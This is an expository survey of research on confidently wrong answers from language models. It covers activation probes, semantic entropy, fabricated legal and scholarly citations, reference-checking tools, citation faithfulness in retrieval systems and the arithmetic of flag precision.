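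In one test, answers from the base version of Mistral counted as "certain" if their token probability exceeded 0.5, which is a generous use of the word. About 20% of its wrong answers passed that threshold. In the chat version, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or more, which is more worrying because a builder might well choose 0.9 as a cautious threshold.

#### Ordinary prompts that cause errors

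Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with more ordinary prompts, including some that asked for accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B normally answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses. The models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had earlier answered correctly six times out of six, depending on the model, question set and type of prompt.

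Between 9% and 43% of the errors under realistic prompts were high-certainty. These are percentages of errors, so the share of all answers that were confidently wrong is smaller. Mistral, for example, gave wrong answers to about 9% of the Natural Questions items it could answer, and about 40% of such errors had a high token probability. That comes to fewer than 4 confident errors per 100 answerable questions. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives about 1 in 100. Both estimates are rough because each combines two percentages from slightly different sets of prompts.

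The experiment also excludes questions the models couldn't answer in the first place. Mistral failed all six attempts on 64% of the Natural Questions items. There may be far more confident errors on those questions, but they have a different cause.

To check that the models held the missing facts, the researchers used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it answers. They calculated these numbers from the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers. Steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so it should work better on errors that the model could have avoided. It corrected 13% to 21% of those errors, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions that the model had always answered wrong. This supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, although steering left most of both uncorrected.

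The prompt's wording may not explain every new error, because the number of worked examples also fell from three to one. A cleaner test would change only the instructions.

#### Are these errors just noise?

Some wrong answers will have high certainty by chance, so Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions caused confident errors under different prompts. With certainty measured by token probability, Mistral's confident errors on Natural Questions under two prompts overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors are therefore not random, but this doesn't prove that they have a special mechanism. Some questions may have a wrong answer that the model tends to give under many prompts.

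Methods that rely on certainty did poorly on these errors, partly because of how the researchers chose the errors. Probes did better. A probe trained on errors from one type of prompt lost less than five percentage points when tested on errors from another. Another probe, trained on data with a high share of confident errors, beat the existing methods on such errors by 1% to 5%.

A second model could also help. Among questions that two models could both answer, their errors overlapped by only 9% to 16%. (The formula described in *HACK* couldn't produce values that high, so these figures are probably shared errors divided by errors made by either model.) So when a prompt misleads one model, another will often answer correctly, and the disagreement can serve as a warning. This doesn't help with questions that neither model can answer.

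### The same wrong answer every time

Repeated sampling can't reveal uncertainty if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues examined this problem in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, published in March 2026. They tested four small open models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). For each question, the model gave one answer, which a language model graded for correctness, and ten more, which were used to compute semantic entropy.

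The study compared semantic entropy, a correctness probe, and a small classifier trained to combine their scores. The probe reads the model's activations at the last token before the answer begins and estimates whether the model will answer the question correctly. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
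| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The semantic entropy and probe scores were only moderately correlated, so each could add information the other lacked. For example, many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. Entropy couldn't rank these answers, but the probe gave them a range of risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones.

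Having many answers at zero entropy also limits how safe a selective system can be. Suppose 60 of 150 questions have zero entropy and 12 of those 60 answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that accepts any answers accepts all 60, so the lowest selective risk is 20%. If a probe can rank those 60 answers so that the top 40 contain only two errors, the system can answer those 40 questions with a risk of 5%.

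Phillips and colleagues found such a *risk floor* for Ministral on BioASQ. With the entropy-based scores, the system couldn't get selective risk below 15% while answering a useful share of the questions. Adding the correctness probe lowered the floor.

#### Missing the chosen error rate

AUROC doesn't show whether a system will keep to a promised error rate. *Target calibration error* (TCE) measures this directly. The builder picks a range of target error rates, sets a threshold for each one on calibration data, and measures the selective risk on test data:

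TCE = average of |measured risk − target risk|.

If the target risks are 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and the measured risks are 15%, 15%, 21% and 29%, the gaps are 10, 5, 1 and 1 percentage points. The TCE is their mean, 4.25 points, or 0.0425. Most of the error comes from the two strictest targets, which matter most in a clinic. A risk below the target also counts as an error, so a builder should check the direction of each gap.

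For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe lowered TCE from 0.071 to 0.061 for semantic entropy and from 0.187 to 0.070 for average token log-probability. But semantic entropy with the probe ranked answers slightly worse overall, with AUROC falling from 0.811 to 0.791, even though it did better in the confident region where a strict threshold lies.

The results only partly support the broader claim that combining the scores improves detection. Averaged over the four models, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.826 to 0.839, but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.744 on BioASQ and from 0.702 to 0.691 on MedicalQA. TCE also got worse in several cases, rising from 0.197 to 0.389 for Qwen on BioASQ. Adding the probe to token log-probability, which was a poor score for most of these models, produced much larger and more consistent gains.

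Each test set contained only about 150 questions, so a strict threshold might accept just 30 answers. One extra error would then raise the risk by more than three percentage points. The models also had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, and larger models may repeat wrong answers more or less often. A builder can check this for a given model by counting the wrong answers with zero entropy in the labelled test set. A probe is worth adding only if there are many.

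### Subjects with little training text

A model can also be confidently wrong about a whole subject. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) compares questions about two data protection laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has 99 articles and appears all over the web. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) is newer, has 43 articles, and has been written about much less.

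The benchmark has 60 questions about each law, every one in both Arabic and English. Twenty-four ask which article governs some matter, such as transferring data abroad. Another 18 ask whether a named article covers a stated subject, and half of these name the wrong article. The remaining 18 are trap questions, for which no article is the right answer.

The trap questions are based on plausible mistakes. One asks which article of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline appears only in the law's implementing regulations. Others ask about a fixed compensation of 500 euros, or about rights that the GDPR grants and the PDPL doesn't. Another asks about Article 32 of the PDPL. Saudi Arabia has repealed that article, so any description of its current subject is a fabrication.

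Alrajeh tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B in July 2026. The prompt always allowed the model to reply that no such article exists or that it was unsure, so it never had to invent an article number. A program checked the replies against a reference list compiled from the official texts. The resulting labels come close to measuring grounding, because a citation counts as correct only if the article governs the matter asked about.

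| Model | Right article, GDPR | Right article, PDPL | Fabricated, all GDPR questions | Fabricated, all PDPL questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% |

The language of the trap questions made little difference. Models fabricated an article in 30% of English replies and 31% of Arabic ones. They correctly declined 89% of the GDPR traps but only 50% of the PDPL traps. Fabrication was most frequent on the deadline traps, at two-thirds of the replies, although there were only nine of these.

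#### Confidence in invented citations

The models' stated confidence was almost as high for fabricated citations as for correct responses, averaging 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. Of the 90 fabricated citations, 91% scored at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have withheld only 8. Alrajeh concludes that no threshold could separate fabricated citations from correct ones without rejecting most of the correct ones. But the study doesn't report AUROC, so it is hard to tell how much a builder could gain from small differences in confidence, such as between 0.95 and 0.99.

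The name of the law is a much better warning. Of the 90 fabrications, 82 concerned the PDPL, so declining every question about that law would have avoided all 82. It would also have lost the correct answers, but overall accuracy on that law was only 29% to 46%. This is a real case of the rare-subject problem from the calibration example, and it can be addressed in the same way, by calibrating the score or setting the threshold separately for each law.

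The invented citations were also hard to spot by eye. On PDPL questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The models also kept returning to a few articles, and wrongly cited Article 13, on informing people about the use of their data, 12 times. On questions about rights that only the GDPR contains, they never copied the GDPR's article number, so a reader couldn't catch the mistake by recognising a European citation. Alrajeh recommends looking up each cited article in the official text before showing the answer.

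#### What the comparison leaves open

Alrajeh attributes the gap to how often each law appears in training data, but the study didn't measure that. The explanation is reasonable and agrees with the theory that models make more errors on facts that appear only once in training. But the two laws also differ in other ways. Amendments to the Saudi law may have left older versions online, and some of its rules are in separate regulations. Testing a dozen laws with different amounts of online coverage would make the explanation easier to judge.

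The study collected only 372 of its 720 planned responses, 55 of them from Gemini, because the free services capped the number of questions. The questions were in random order, so the missing responses shouldn't favour either law, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The figures for small groups, such as the nine deadline traps, are much less certain. Alrajeh chose free and openly available models because many people in the region use them, and turned off Gemini's reasoning. Paid models with reasoning may do better, particularly at declining traps.

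### Names that seem familiar

Another proposed cause of confident fabrication is an internal signal that a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) studied how such signals relate to hallucination. Anthropic researchers proposed a similar explanation for Claude in 2025, after tracing its circuits, the paths of activations that lead to an output. In this account, a model tends to decline to answer when it doesn't recognise a name, but recognition switches off that tendency. The model can then fabricate an answer if the name is familiar but it has learned few facts about the person.

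A model might invent the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation because it recognises his name, which appears on many research papers, while few texts mention the title. Recognition could explain the error, but the model could also make it because it has learned that such questions usually receive a specific answer.

If the explanation is right, tests with invented names will miss the problem, since those names shouldn't trigger the familiarity signal. A builder could test for it by asking obscure questions about well-known people. If the confidence score stays high when the answers are wrong, it may be measuring familiarity with the person rather than knowledge of the fact. A probe that reads only the question could make the same mistake. Scoring each name or date in the answer, as Obeso and colleagues do, should be less prone to this mistake because their labels apply to each specific detail.

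### Sorting errors by rephrasing the question

These causes are hard to tell apart from a single wrong answer. Kim and colleagues propose a test, published in October 2026, that needs no access to a model's activations. They ask the question again in different words, without adding hints, and also vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. They then give each question that the model originally got wrong one of three labels:

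- **Semantic illusion:** at least one version of the question produces the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no version produces the right answer, but at least one leads the model to express doubt or decline.
- **Confabulation:** every version produces a wrong answer without any expression of doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. The errors that Simhi and colleagues induced would mostly count as semantic illusions, since the models could answer the same questions correctly under another prompt.

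"Confabulation" is more confusing, because Farquhar and colleagues use the word for wrong answers that vary between samples, such as the one about sotorasib. Kim and colleagues would class that answer as a semantic illusion, because the model sometimes answers the question correctly. A detector that works on "confabulations" in one study may therefore fail on those in the other.

#### How much the labels reveal

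The experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without supplying any documents. Each question had 30 paraphrases, but about ten were enough to reproduce most of the labels (kappa of about 0.8). The labels were also more stable than the wording of the answers. Across conditions, Llama's responses matched exactly only 34% of the time, while the labels agreed 85% of the time.

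Testing more paraphrases of a question can reclassify an error from a confabulation to a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough to make it a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of errors where the model can't retrieve the fact.

The rule sets a low bar for accessible knowledge. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama only 13%. Luck could account for some of these. A model that guesses independently with a 5% chance of success each time has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six, so the two teams use "knowledge" for very different levels of reliability.

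#### Inviting "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labelled the questions twice, first using only instructions that asked for an answer, then adding one that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. They also measured how often seven uncertainty-based detectors missed the errors in each group.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, no invitation | 36% | 62% | 2% |
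| Missed by the average detector | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Share of errors, with invitation | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by the average detector | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Inviting the model to express doubt reduced confabulations from 36% of the errors to 4%. The model could therefore express doubt about most of the errors that survived every rephrasing, if a prompt allowed it. This is encouraging because adding such an instruction takes almost no effort.

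But this doesn't mean the model would express doubt to most users. One "I don't know" among all the versions of a question was enough to change its label, even if the model gave a confident wrong answer to the original. A builder should measure how often inviting the model to say "I don't know" works in the exact prompt the system will use, and how many right answers the model loses. With a similar instruction, GPT-5 mini lost more than half of its right answers in the I-CALM tests.

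The remaining errors were harder to detect, and the average detector missed 50.4% of them. Detectors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. These errors are also a small group. Per 100 errors of all kinds, the average detector would miss about 2 confabulations, 23 semantic illusions and 10 errors with expressed uncertainty, so most of the missed errors are ones that some rephrasing could correct.

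Kim and colleagues also criticise the detectors for giving their highest scores to expressed uncertainty, which the researchers don't count as hallucination. That criticism is only partly fair, because the detectors received only the original question, and the model may have answered it confidently but wrongly. Flagging such an answer is useful, whatever the model outputs under another prompt.

#### Which signals detect which errors

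The full comparison covered 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. Kim and colleagues grouped those that use uncertainty by where they find it:

- Signals from the model's wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no words of doubt.
- Signals from internal activations were the best of the uncertainty signals at detecting confabulations.
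- Signals from agreement between samples were the most useful for correcting semantic illusions, where different attempts can produce different answers.

Each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group, so the ranking could change with a few more detectors. But the result for activations agrees with the other evidence that probes can find errors that methods based on wording and sampling miss.

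Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but less than 4% of the confabulations. Methods that used external knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. Rephrasing the question is therefore an easy first test. If no version produces the right answer, the system probably needs a source or should decline to answer.

### What should count as a hallucination

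The labels depend on the definition of "hallucination", which is disputed. Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors should count, because expressed doubt warns the reader to check. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 36 counted any factual error as a hallucination, 32 counted only confident or plausible errors, 19 counted text that was unfaithful to a source, and 4 counted contradictions within a response.

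The next table applies the three main definitions to some earlier examples.

| Answer | Confident error | Any factual error | Unfaithful to a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong birthday, stated flatly | Yes | Yes | No source to compare |
| A wrong birthday after "I'm not sure, but" | No | Yes | No source to compare |
| A birthday guessed correctly | No | No | No source to compare |
| "2+2=5", repeated from a supplied document | Yes | Yes | No |
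| "2+2=4", when the supplied document states 5 | No | No | Yes |

Of 24 first authors who answered a survey by Kim and colleagues, 23 agreed with them that hallucination and uncertainty should be separate, although only 4 had separated them in their own work. Combining the two can make a detector look good because it finds answers in which the model has already admitted doubt.

The case for a broader definition is that an invented detail can do harm even when the model expresses doubt, because a reader may copy a hedged citation into a document and leave out the hedge. A definition limited to confident errors could also exclude the inventions that Jung and Gonen found inside abstentions. Simhi and colleagues use the broad definition, counting any answer that differs from the reference answer, and record certainty separately. This keeps hedged errors in the data and still lets a builder count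 the confident ones.

Neither of these definitions covers the correctly guessed birthday that no source supports. The source-based definition can be used to detect such a guess only if the model has a document to work from. A builder can avoid much of the dispute by recording support, correctness and expressed doubt in separate columns, because readers can then apply any of the definitions to the same answers.

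### Signals that still help

The table matches each kind of confident error with the scores it can mislead. The suggestions for familiar names are untested.

| Case | Signal fooled | Signal that still helps |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt leads the model to a wrong answer that it normally avoids | Token probability and semantic entropy | A probe, a rephrased question or a second model that can answer it |
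| The model repeats one wrong answer | Semantic entropy and self-consistency | A correctness probe, most clearly for Qwen3 4B |
| The subject has little training text | Stated confidence | A separate threshold for the subject, and a lookup of each citation |
| The name is familiar but the fact is not | Possibly any score based on the question alone | Possibly a probe that scores each detail in the answer |
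| The error survives rephrasing and an invitation to say "I don't know" | Expressed doubt | Signals from internal activations |

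## Checking claims against sources at answer time

A confidence score depends only on the model, so a threshold that accepts grounded answers also accepts fabricated ones with equally high scores. Checking answers against sources adds evidence from outside the model. In the calibration example, 30 of the 600 answers that scored 0.95 were fabricated. Suppose a checker catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of grounded answers, and its errors are independent of the confidence score. It would remove 24 of the fabrications and 57 grounded answers. Selective risk would fall from 5% to 1.2%, and coverage from 60% to 52%.

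When an answer cites a source, a checker can ask three separate questions:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Did the model use it, or attach it afterwards?

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates two ways a citation can fail, using a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. If the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife, the source exists but doesn't support the claim. If the model answers from memory and then cites a page that names Berlin as the capital, the source supports the claim but the model didn't use it.

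### Whether the source exists

A program that checks a reference usually works in four steps:

1. Split the reference into fields, such as title, authors, year, journal and identifier.
2. Look up the identifier, which may be a web address or a DOI (a permanent code for a publication).
3. If that fails, search scholarly databases for the title.
4. Compare each field with the record found, and label the reference as matching, conflicting or unresolved.

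An ordinary chatbot can follow these steps. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) describes a pilot that used 100 references from student dissertations, with ten replaced by invented ones and the details of ten more corrupted. Claude Sonnet 5 caught all ten invented references. Gemini Flash 3.5 caught all but one, whose title resembled that of a real paper. Ali and Elawady don't report how many of the 80 untouched references the chatbots flagged, so the pilot can't show how much work the method would save.

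#### How close a match has to be

The measured rate of fabrication depends heavily on the matching rule. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercially available models for references in four academic fields and collected 69,557 of them. A program compared each one with three databases and computed

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement,

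where each part runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words in both. If one word in a ten-word title is wrong, the similarity is 9/11. With the right authors but the wrong year, such a reference would score about 69.

For the main figures, Naser counts any reference that scores below 80 as hallucinated. Hallucination rates then ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a threshold of 65, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%, and the rate over all ten models fell from 42% to 17%. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of cited works that don't exist. A model with web search checked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Only 6% of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated had no detectable resemblance to any publication.

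The models made more errors when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for classic papers (74% against 55% by the strict rule). They also did worse in structural engineering (50%) than in language processing and AI (27%). Both gaps fit the theory that models fabricate more where they had less training text, though Naser didn't measure the training data.

Agreement between models can serve as an easy first filter. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. The filter also discards real but obscure works, and the models already favoured papers with many citations.

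#### Dead links and invented links

Models with web search still cite links that don't work. In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch examined the links that ten systems had given in reports on 100 research questions (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). Their program tried each link and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. It labelled a dead link "stale" if the archive had a copy and "hallucinated" if it had none.

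The share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the ten systems. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but the method can also overcount, because a real page may have disappeared before the archive copied it. The number of links is also uncertain, since the abstract gives 53,090 for this test but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269.

Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. This difference reflects Gemini's agent more than deep research in general. Gemini's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the average for ordinary search, and about two-thirds of its dead links were stale.

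Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links while they write. They report that the share of links confirmed dead fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it. In a sample of these, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final rates.

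A model can also replace a dead link without improving the answer. It can search for any live page on the topic, and the tool doesn't test whether the new page supports the claim.

#### CiteTracer

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes CiteTracer, a more elaborate reference checker from May 2026. To save time, it starts with the quickest checks and stops once it finds a matching record. It looks in a store of references it has already verified, then follows any link in the reference, then queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the web. A program compares the fields, and language models evaluate the cases that fixed rules can't settle.

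CiteTracer has a third verdict, "potential", for references that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, such as one that lists an author as "Kate" instead of "Katherine" or gives page numbers that no database records. Without this verdict, a checker has to label every doubtful reference as either real or fabricated.

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references that the organisers of two conferences had found in rejected submissions. It labelled 929 (97.1%) "hallucinated" and the other 28 "potential", so it accepted none as real. But the set contained no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

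Li and colleagues measured the false alarm rate on a second set, which they built from genuine references. CiteTracer wrongly labelled 34 of 1,023 (3.3%) as hallucinated when it read them from structured files, and 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) when it extracted them from PDFs.

On the structured files, GPT-5.5 with an audit prompt caught 97% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 6% of the genuine ones. On the "potential" class, it gave the expected verdict for only 29% of references. That low score partly reflects how the class is defined. Most of its references contain a detail, such as a page range, that Li and colleagues invented and that no database could contradict. GPT-5.5 usually labelled these references hallucinated, which counts as an error even when the detail is made up.

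### From generated test cases to real ones

Altered references are easy to produce in bulk, but a checker's results on them may not carry over to references that people submit. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same checkers on both kinds in *CiteAudit*. The generated set has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 with deliberate errors. The real set has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from scholarly manuscripts. The table gives the share of faulty references each checker caught and the share of genuine ones it wrongly flagged, calculated from the published counts.

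| Checker | Caught, generated | Wrongly flagged, generated | Caught, real | Wrongly flagged, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |

GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 55.9%, almost entirely because it began to reject genuine references. Gemini 3 Pro's error rates barely changed, however, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made far fewer false alarms on the real set. The accuracy of CiteAudit's own system fell only from 96.6% to 94.9%.

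Shi and colleagues argue that their generated errors resemble real ones, because GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72% of each. That comparison omits genuine references, on which GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled. Real reference lists contain odd formats and missing fields that can make a correct entry look wrong, so builders should measure false alarms on reference lists from their system's actual users. Shi and colleagues also found that chatbots don't reliably search when prompted to, so some verdicts may rest on memory.

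### Whether the source supports the claim

Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of generative search engines in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Those systems are old, but the figure suggests that unsupported claims can be much more common than invented links.

The usual automatic test is for *entailment*, meaning that a passage implies a claim. A program finds the relevant passage in the cited source and gives it, with the claim, to a classifier, which labels the passage as implying the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. These outcomes correspond to the labels "supported", "contradicted" and "not found" in a test set. For an invented legal citation, the program would compare the claim with the text of the cited article.

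In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model attaches a citation to the single word "tallest". The classifier can test that word only after someone expands it to the full claim, "the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world".

Researchers often report *citation precision*, the share of citations whose source supports the claim, and *citation recall*, the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Precision alone can mislead, because every citation could be correct while the fact the user wanted has no source. For example, a model was asked how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, and it answered "three months". It attached five citations to the word "novel" and to the title, which the question had already given, but none to the three months.

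An entailment score needs the same testing as any other confidence score. In Cherif's comparison, both entailment checks ranked answers little better than chance, although the labels recorded whether answers were correct rather than whether the sources supported them.

### Whether the model used the source

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *faithful* if the source supports the claim and also helped cause the model to make it. They contrast this with *post-rationalization*, in which a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that seems to fit. Systems that write an answer first and search for sources afterwards do this by design.

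Whether a model relied on the source it cites or answered from memory may not matter to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there. It matters more when documents change. If a company updates its refund policy, for example, a model that relies on the document will give the new terms, while a model that answers from memory may give the old terms and cite the new document.

The most direct way to test whether an answer depends on the cited passage is to remove the passage and ask again. If the answer changes, the passage probably influenced it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may have used the passage the first time even though it could have answered without it. A more precise test is to edit the passage, for example by changing a date, and check whether the answer changes to match.

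#### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues list sensitivity to such edits as one condition of faithfulness, but their experiment tests another condition, that adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't change which document the model cites if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents with citations. After it answered a question, they copied a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again.

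When the same phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random document, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited the documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control in a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. For passages the model hadn't cited, the control rate was zero, and four planted words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3% of claims on questions about general web pages.

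The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model still cited all of these passages somewhere in its new answer, so the 79% to 90% that it cited after planting are not strong evidence of post-rationalization. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so part of their 55% may also be citations that the model would have made without planting.

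One of Khan and Bhuyan's examples also shows a problem with the test. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions the Joker, and the model cited the summary instead. The model may have matched words regardless of meaning. But the altered summary now contained the words of the claim, so the model may also have been following its instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this second reading and haven't checked by hand how often it applies.

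They describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The original citation to the Ledger article was correct, and the model may well have used the article. The experiment measures how easily planted words can move a citation, so it provides only indirect evidence about citations in unaltered documents.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. The agents' rates were sometimes slightly lower and sometimes slightly higher than the original model's. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of three percentage points for one agent on the web questions. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so a small improvement remains possible. Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same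 five passages and turned off the searches that the agents normally run themselves.

### Whether the documents can answer the question

If the system never found the right documents, checking the finished answer catches the problem late. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, propose a test that can run earlier because, unlike entailment, it needs only the question and the documents. A question has *sufficient context* if the documents contain enough information for a definite and plausible answer.

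Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and a document states that he lives in Paris. This context is insufficient because Paris could be in France or Texas. If the document adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the context becomes sufficient.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. An entailment model matched 83%, even though it also received the reference answer, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

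#### When the documents fall short

The models in the study, all from 2024, often gave wrong answers when they should have abstained. Adding documents also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is welcome, because documents let a model answer questions it couldn't before. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added context may raise a model's confidence, but they didn't measure confidence in this comparison. Sánchez's 2026 test of newer models offers some support, because they often stated high confidence in wrong answers when the folder held irrelevant documents.

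A system that abstains whenever the context is insufficient would lose some correct answers. The models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes by guessing between two options and sometimes by supplying a missing fact from memory. Whether to keep those answers depends on whether answers are labeled for correctness or for support in the documents. A system that promises grounded answers should withhold them, because the documents don't support them.

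Joren and colleagues used correctness as the label and therefore combined both signals. A logistic regression estimates the chance of a wrong answer as

risk = σ(*a* × confidence + *b* × sufficiency + *c*),

where sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the three other numbers are fitted to labelled answers. The system abstains when the risk is too high. This works for the same reason as separate calibration for a rare subject, since two answers with equal confidence can now get different scores.

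At the same coverage, the combination raised the share of correct answers by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5% at about 70% coverage. On Musique, a harder set that requires several facts per question, Gemma answered only 18% correctly. The fitted weight on sufficiency there was zero, so adding that signal had no effect.

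A sufficient document can still be wrong, like the earlier one that stated 2+2=5, and an answer that repeats its error can pass every check described here. To catch such errors, a builder has to restrict which sources the system may use or compare several independent ones.

### How many flags are right

As with the model judge used for labelling, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common fabrications are. If a share *f* of claims is fabricated, and the checker catches a share *c* of them and wrongly flags a share *w* of grounded claims, then

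share of flags that are right = *cf* / (*cf* + *w*(1 − *f*)).

The table applies this to 1,000 claims and a checker that catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 10% of grounded claims.

| | 20% fabricated | 2% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 160 | 16 |
| Grounded claims flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Flags that are right | 67% | 14% |
| Fabrications passed | 40 | 4 |
| Grounded claims passed | 720 | 882 |
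| Passed claims that are fabricated | 5.3% | 0.5% |

Suppose a checker catches 80% of fabricated claims and wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. If 20% of claims are fabricated, deleting every flagged claim removes two fabrications for each grounded claim lost. If 2% are fabricated, doing so removes 16 fabrications and 98 grounded claims from every 1,000 claims, so 14% of flags are right. Catching every fabrication would raise that share to only 17%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

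The same arithmetic explains much of an apparent decline in CiteAudit. Its flags were right 94.7% of the time on the generated set and 74.9% on the real one. In the generated set, 41% of references were faulty, compared with 14% in the real one. Even if the error rates had stayed the same, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 80%, so only around 6 of the 20 percentage points come from worse performance.

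Fabricated references may be rarer still in ordinary manuscripts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 references are fabricated, and CiteTracer reads them from PDFs with the error rates that Li and colleagues measured. It would flag about 97 fabricated references and 673 genuine ones, so about seven in eight flags would be wrong. Li and colleagues advise people to verify every flag before acting on it. A second automatic check can reduce the number of flags to verify, but only if it makes different mistakes. Two programs that search the same databases will both fail to find a genuine paper that is missing from all of them.

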